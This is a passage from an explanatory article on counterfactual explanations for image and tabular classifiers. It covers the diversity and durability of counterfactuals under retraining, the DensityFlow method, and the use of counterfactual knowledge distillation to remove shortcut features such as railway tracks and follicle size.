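The sparsity is 0.95 if "smiling" moves by 2 and every other attribute by 0.1, and zero if all the attributes move equally. Like the non-adversarial rate, sparsity is measured only on successful flips, so ACE scored 99.5% on the square images even though it rarely flipped the classifier there.

### Running the search again

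For two counterfactuals of the same input, Bender and colleagues compute

diversity = 1 − cos(angle between the two changes)

The applicant can get the loan by raising either her income by 0.5 or her savings by 0.6. These two changes are at right angles, so their diversity is 1. Two changes in the same direction have a diversity of 0.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence that only one route exists. On the square images, random restarts had an average diversity of 7%, but SCE's rule against repeating an earlier change raised it to 96%. High diversity doesn't prove that the routes are real, because two unrelated patterns of static are also almost at right angles and so count as diverse. Each end point therefore has to pass the earlier checks by itself.

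When runs disagree, the cause may be the search or the model. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a way to tell which, using data from four online courses. The researchers kept the model fixed and explained its predictions for the same 100 students per course five times, each time with a different random seed for the search. They also trained the model five times with different seeds, then compared how much each feature's importance varied in the two cases. Changing only the model's starting weights led to considerably different importance scores.

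A small change to the input can also change the explanation for a harmless reason. Suppose the bank's score is the larger of income and savings. An applicant with income 0.50 and savings 0.49 is closest to approval by raising income, while one with income 0.49 and savings 0.50 is closest by raising savings. The two routes are almost equally long, so a tiny difference in the input determines which one the search reports. Showing both routes solves this, but if the whole list of routes changes between nearly identical applicants, something is wrong.

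Another useful check is to make a hundred copies of the counterfactual application, vary each one slightly, and count how many still get the loan. If the search stopped exactly on a straight decision boundary, about half will be refused.

### Good scores for useless explanations

Researchers commonly judge image counterfactuals by closeness to the original, realism and flip rate (how often the classifier's label changes). Noise that makes a classifier label a cat as a dog can do well on all three, because it changes the label but hardly anything a person can see. Replacing the cat with a stock photograph of a dog would also score very well on realism and flip rate, but it would teach the viewer nothing about how this classifier recognises dogs.

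Bender and colleagues left distance and realism scores out of their evaluation of DiDAE. Realism scores such as FID describe a whole set of images, so they can't show whether a single explanation is realistic. A method can get a good distance score by spreading faint changes over the picture. If a face is already halfway between smiling and serious, a few faint changes can flip the label, but a viewer learns more from a clear change to the mouth.

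An unrealistic picture can therefore be the better explanation. Suppose a search adds a flat green rectangle under a cat, and the classifier then labels the picture "dog". The picture looks fake, but it exposes the classifier's reliance on lawns. A realistic picture that turned the cat into a dog and also added a lawn would hide this fault, because either change could explain the new label.

An ugly change is not necessarily meaningful. SCE often painted masks and odd textures onto faces, and Bender and colleagues consider these meaningless even though they flipped the predictions of both the classifier and the surrogate. A good test is whether a person can name the change, make it by hand in other photographs, and get the same effect.

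### When the bank retrains its network

An explanation can pass every check and stop being true next month, because banks retrain their models. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, generated counterfactuals for a network and tested them on two sets of 100 near-copies of it. In one set, each copy had different random starting weights. In the other, all the copies had the same starting weights, but each lacked a different row of the training data. These are the results for the German loans:

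| Method | Fail after removing one row | Fail with new starting weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of absolute changes | 41% | 56% | 1.33 |
| PGD with the smallest limit that works | 28% | 61% | 1.02 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's prototypes | 25% | 40% | 5.37 |
| Search among a VAE's codes | 20% | 35% | 7.15 |
| PGD, then Stable Neighbor Search | 0% | 12% | 3.03 |

If this bank used either of the first two methods and retrained from new starting weights, more than half of its letters would become false.

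Simple arithmetic explains a failure rate of about half. The applicant whose score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 starts at −3, and the nearest approval has a score of exactly 0. If retraining shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of the retrained models would refuse her at that point. To reduce that to 5%, her score has to reach 0.82. She would then need about £4,600 more in savings and £6,100 more in income, instead of £3,600 and £4,800, so the change is 27% larger.

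This doesn't explain the Seizure dataset, where 94% of PGD's counterfactuals failed. Nearly every other network classified them differently from the one used in the search, so the changes probably exploited quirks of that one network.

Going further past the boundary isn't a reliable remedy. A longer step would always be safer if there were one straight boundary, but a neural network's boundary bends and can have several parts, so moving away from one part may bring the applicant close to another. Black and colleagues found that distance accounted for 17% of the variation in failure rates on one dataset and at most 6% on the other five.

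Their own method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from a finished counterfactual and looks nearby for the point x′ with the largest value of

∫₀¹ σ(t·x′) dt

Here σ is the network's probability for the wanted class, and t·x′ runs along the straight line from zero to x′. The value is high if the network is confident at x′ and already fairly confident at points well before it on the line, so a sudden jump in the score is unlikely. Black and colleagues give a supporting proof, but it covers only retraining of the last layer and doesn't directly limit the failure rate. The experiments are better evidence. On the German loans, the method cut PGD's failure rate from 61% to 12% but tripled the distance.

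Other kinds of model have the same problem. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) tested ensembles whose training involves chance, such as random forests. With naive methods, often fewer than half of the counterfactuals remained valid, and on the most complex dataset fewer than 20% did.

The explanation is still true of the decision the applicant received, and she can use it to contest that decision. It is much less useful as advice, because she may spend a year saving and then apply to a different network.

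### Looking for changes that many models accept

Tan and colleagues introduced DensityFlow in 2026 to find counterfactuals that hold for several models at once. They assume that equally good models mostly agree where there are many customers and disagree where there are few, so the method steers towards regions with many customers.

To measure how populated a region is, they train a classifier with one extra class for noise. The noise consists of points spread evenly over a box around the data, one for every five real customers. If z is the classifier's raw score for a class, then after perfect training

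z(class k) − z(noise) = log p(x | class k) + constant

where p(x | class k) is the density of that class's members at x. This follows because the odds of "class k" against "noise" depend on how dense each is at x, and the noise is equally dense everywhere. If approved customers are ten times as common around one point as around another, the difference is about 2.3 higher there, since log 10 ≈ 2.3.

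A second network outputs a velocity for every point and carries the applicant from her own data at time 0 to the counterfactual at time 1. Its training minimises

(loss for the wanted class) + λ₁ ∫ |velocity|² dt + λ₂ max(0, log τ − density score)

The density score is the difference above, and τ sets how low it may fall without a penalty. Finally, Tan and colleagues run the models being explained on the end points, adjust their classifier to match the models' average output, and train the second network further.

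They tested this on seven models per dataset, including a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The models were 84% to 88% accurate on the Adult income data. The table shows how often the seven models gave the desired answer, with the distance in brackets. HELOC contains credit applications, and Blood records whether blood donors give again.

| Dataset | DensityFlow | DensityFlow without querying the seven models | Best other method |
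|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.1% (1.60) | 76.7% | 75.2% (2.61) |
| COMPAS | 72.9% (1.18) | 69.8% | 61.0% (1.54) |
| HELOC | 75.7% (1.81) | 73.4% | 76.5% (1.64) |
| Blood | 66.2% (1.53) | 53.1% | 50.9% (1.55) |

The middle column matters most to a bank that retrains its model, because it can't query next year's model. On Adult, the version in that column beats the best competing method by only 1.5 percentage points. All the figures exclude people whom any of the seven models misclassified, so they describe the easier cases.

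The assumption about populated regions holds only weakly. The models disagreed 1.6 to 2 times as much in the least populated fifth of cases as in the most populated fifth, but the correlation between low density and disagreement was only about 0.2.

More durable counterfactuals often had to be further from the original input. When Tan and colleagues gave more weight to distance, the changes became smaller and fewer models accepted them. On COMPAS, increasing the noise from one point per ten people to one point per person raised acceptance from 68% to 74% and distance from 1.17 to 1.36. On Adult, the same adjustment raised acceptance from 86% to 90% without increasing distance, so the trade-off depends on the data.

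Tan and colleagues warn that historical data may contain few members of some groups. The method would steer members of those groups towards looking like better-represented customers. It also avoids the rare cases where a model's faults tend to appear, so an auditor needs a different method.

### Teaching a classifier to ignore a shortcut

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) goes looking for such faults and uses them to repair the classifier. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced it, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested it much more widely. It works like this:

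1. Generate counterfactuals for the training images.
2. Show a teacher each original next to its counterfactual. The teacher decides whether the change is genuine, meaning that it affects what the label stands for, or spurious.
3. Add the images with spurious changes to the training data under their original labels.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

If the classifier calls a cat on a green lawn a dog, the teacher sees that it is still a cat, and the picture joins the training data as a cat. With enough such pictures, lawns no longer predict the label. (The 2023 paper also adds the genuine changes, labelled with their new class. The printed algorithm from 2025 leaves them out.)

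One test came from toxicology, where researchers count primordial and growing follicles in rat ovaries to find out whether a chemical is harmful. A growing follicle has at least one more layer of cells around the egg and is usually bigger. Classifying by size alone is correct for 82% of the 1,507 images.

Ordinary accuracy would hide this shortcut, so Bender and colleagues averaged the accuracy over four groups, the small and big follicles of each kind. A classifier that used only size would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, for an average of 50%. CFKD raised the real classifier's average from 65.9% to 83.9%. The counterfactuals changed the size of the follicle before the repair and the cells inside it afterwards.

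| Task | Average group accuracy before | Best other repair method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag as shortcut | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The best other methods had an advantage because they received labels showing which images contained the shortcut. CFKD also had help, because its teacher in most of these experiments was a network trained on data without the shortcut. This network stood in for a human expert, and anyone who had one in practice would use it instead of repairing the classifier. On the squares, Bender and colleagues also tried a human teacher, who improved the classifier nearly as reliably as the network did.

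When the teacher answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra images. But the random teacher also added wrongly labelled images, so this comparison isn't neutral. In a better comparison, they added images from the same diffusion model without consulting the classifier, and accuracy on the squares rose only to 54.9%.

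Deciding when to stop requires care because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. Bender and colleagues therefore generate counterfactuals for the validation images and keep the version of the classifier whose counterfactuals the teacher most often accepts as genuine.

The repair doubles as a test of the explanations. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that the repair removes:

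gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

For the squares, this is 43.4 / 48.9, or 89%. Flip rates predict the gain poorly. In the evaluation of SCE, DiME flipped a vision transformer's decision on 90% of the faces with copyright tags, but its gain was −0.4%. SCE flipped only 66.5% and had a gain of 30.9%. However, the gain depends on the teacher, and a few good images may be enough to fix a simple fault, so a high gain doesn't mean every explanation was good.

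### Finding railway tracks in a train classifier

SCE needs about 50 seconds per image, so a thousand counterfactuals take around 14 hours. DiDAE, in the study that Bender and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids the search. It uses a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, to turn a photograph into a list of numbers, z. A dictionary supplies directions in the space of such lists. Ideally, each direction stands for one thing in the picture, such as graffiti. If v is a direction and c measures how strongly it is present, DiDAE computes

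z′ = z + (c′ − c)v

where c′ is the highest or lowest value of c in a set of real images. A diffusion model then draws z′. It reuses noise recorded from the original photograph to keep the rest of the picture similar, much as GDCE-I does for molecules.

To find which directions a classifier relies on, DiDAE fits a linear imitation of it, P(z) = w·z + b, using as few directions as possible. For each photograph and direction v, c must change by −P(z) / (w·v) to reach the imitation's decision boundary. For example, if P(z) is 2 and w·v is −0.5, c must rise by 4. DiDAE draws the edit only if c can change by that amount without leaving the range of real images.

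It then runs the real classifier on the picture and measures c again. If the label has changed and c has moved in the intended direction, the edit counts as a verified flip. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, one direction produced 309 flips in the linear imitation, but only four passed verification.

The most interesting test used a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. The dictionary had 6,144 directions and came from earlier work by other researchers. The direction with the most verified flips changed the body of the car, which is a sensible feature for the classifier to rely on. Railway tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third.

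The track edits revealed a shortcut that nobody had reported, even though they were poor by the usual standards. Many of them recomposed the whole scene, often leaving a view down an empty track, which the classifier labeled a freight car. Verification confirms only that c moved, so something else in the new scene may have contributed to the flip.

The study's first author acted as the teacher and marked the tracks as spurious. One round of CFKD raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the error. This is very weak evidence that the repair was useful. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Each group counts for a quarter of the average, so correcting that one freight car would add 0.9 percentage points, more than the 0.8-point improvement.

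A planted shortcut gave clearer results. Bender and colleagues trained the boat classifier only on fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. DiDAE ranked the water jet first, and the repair raised accuracy on images without a jet from 93.4% to 98.1%. But they had picked the training images with the same dictionary direction, so the dictionary was certain to contain the shortcut.

DiDAE also saves the teacher time, because one verdict can cover every edit along a direction. This worked as well as judging each image separately on the squares, but for blond hair it lowered the gain from 32.7% to 20.9%.

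Bender and colleagues describe DiDAE as up to 2,000 times faster than the state of the art. On the squares, it made 47.8 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE. On tumour tissue, it was only 17 times faster than SCE and slightly slower than FastDiME. These speeds exclude the teacher's work and the time spent training the diffusion model, building the dictionary, fitting the linear imitation and retraining the classifier.

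Bender and colleagues point out that the other methods need a diffusion model of similar size, and that fitting the dictionary and the imitation takes seconds. For everyday photographs, users can download a trained diffusion model and dictionary. In a specialised field, the excluded work can determine whether the method is usable. For tumour tissue, a diffusion model trained from scratch on 1,000 images didn't generate good enough images of tissue, so the team had to adapt one already trained on microscope images of tissue.
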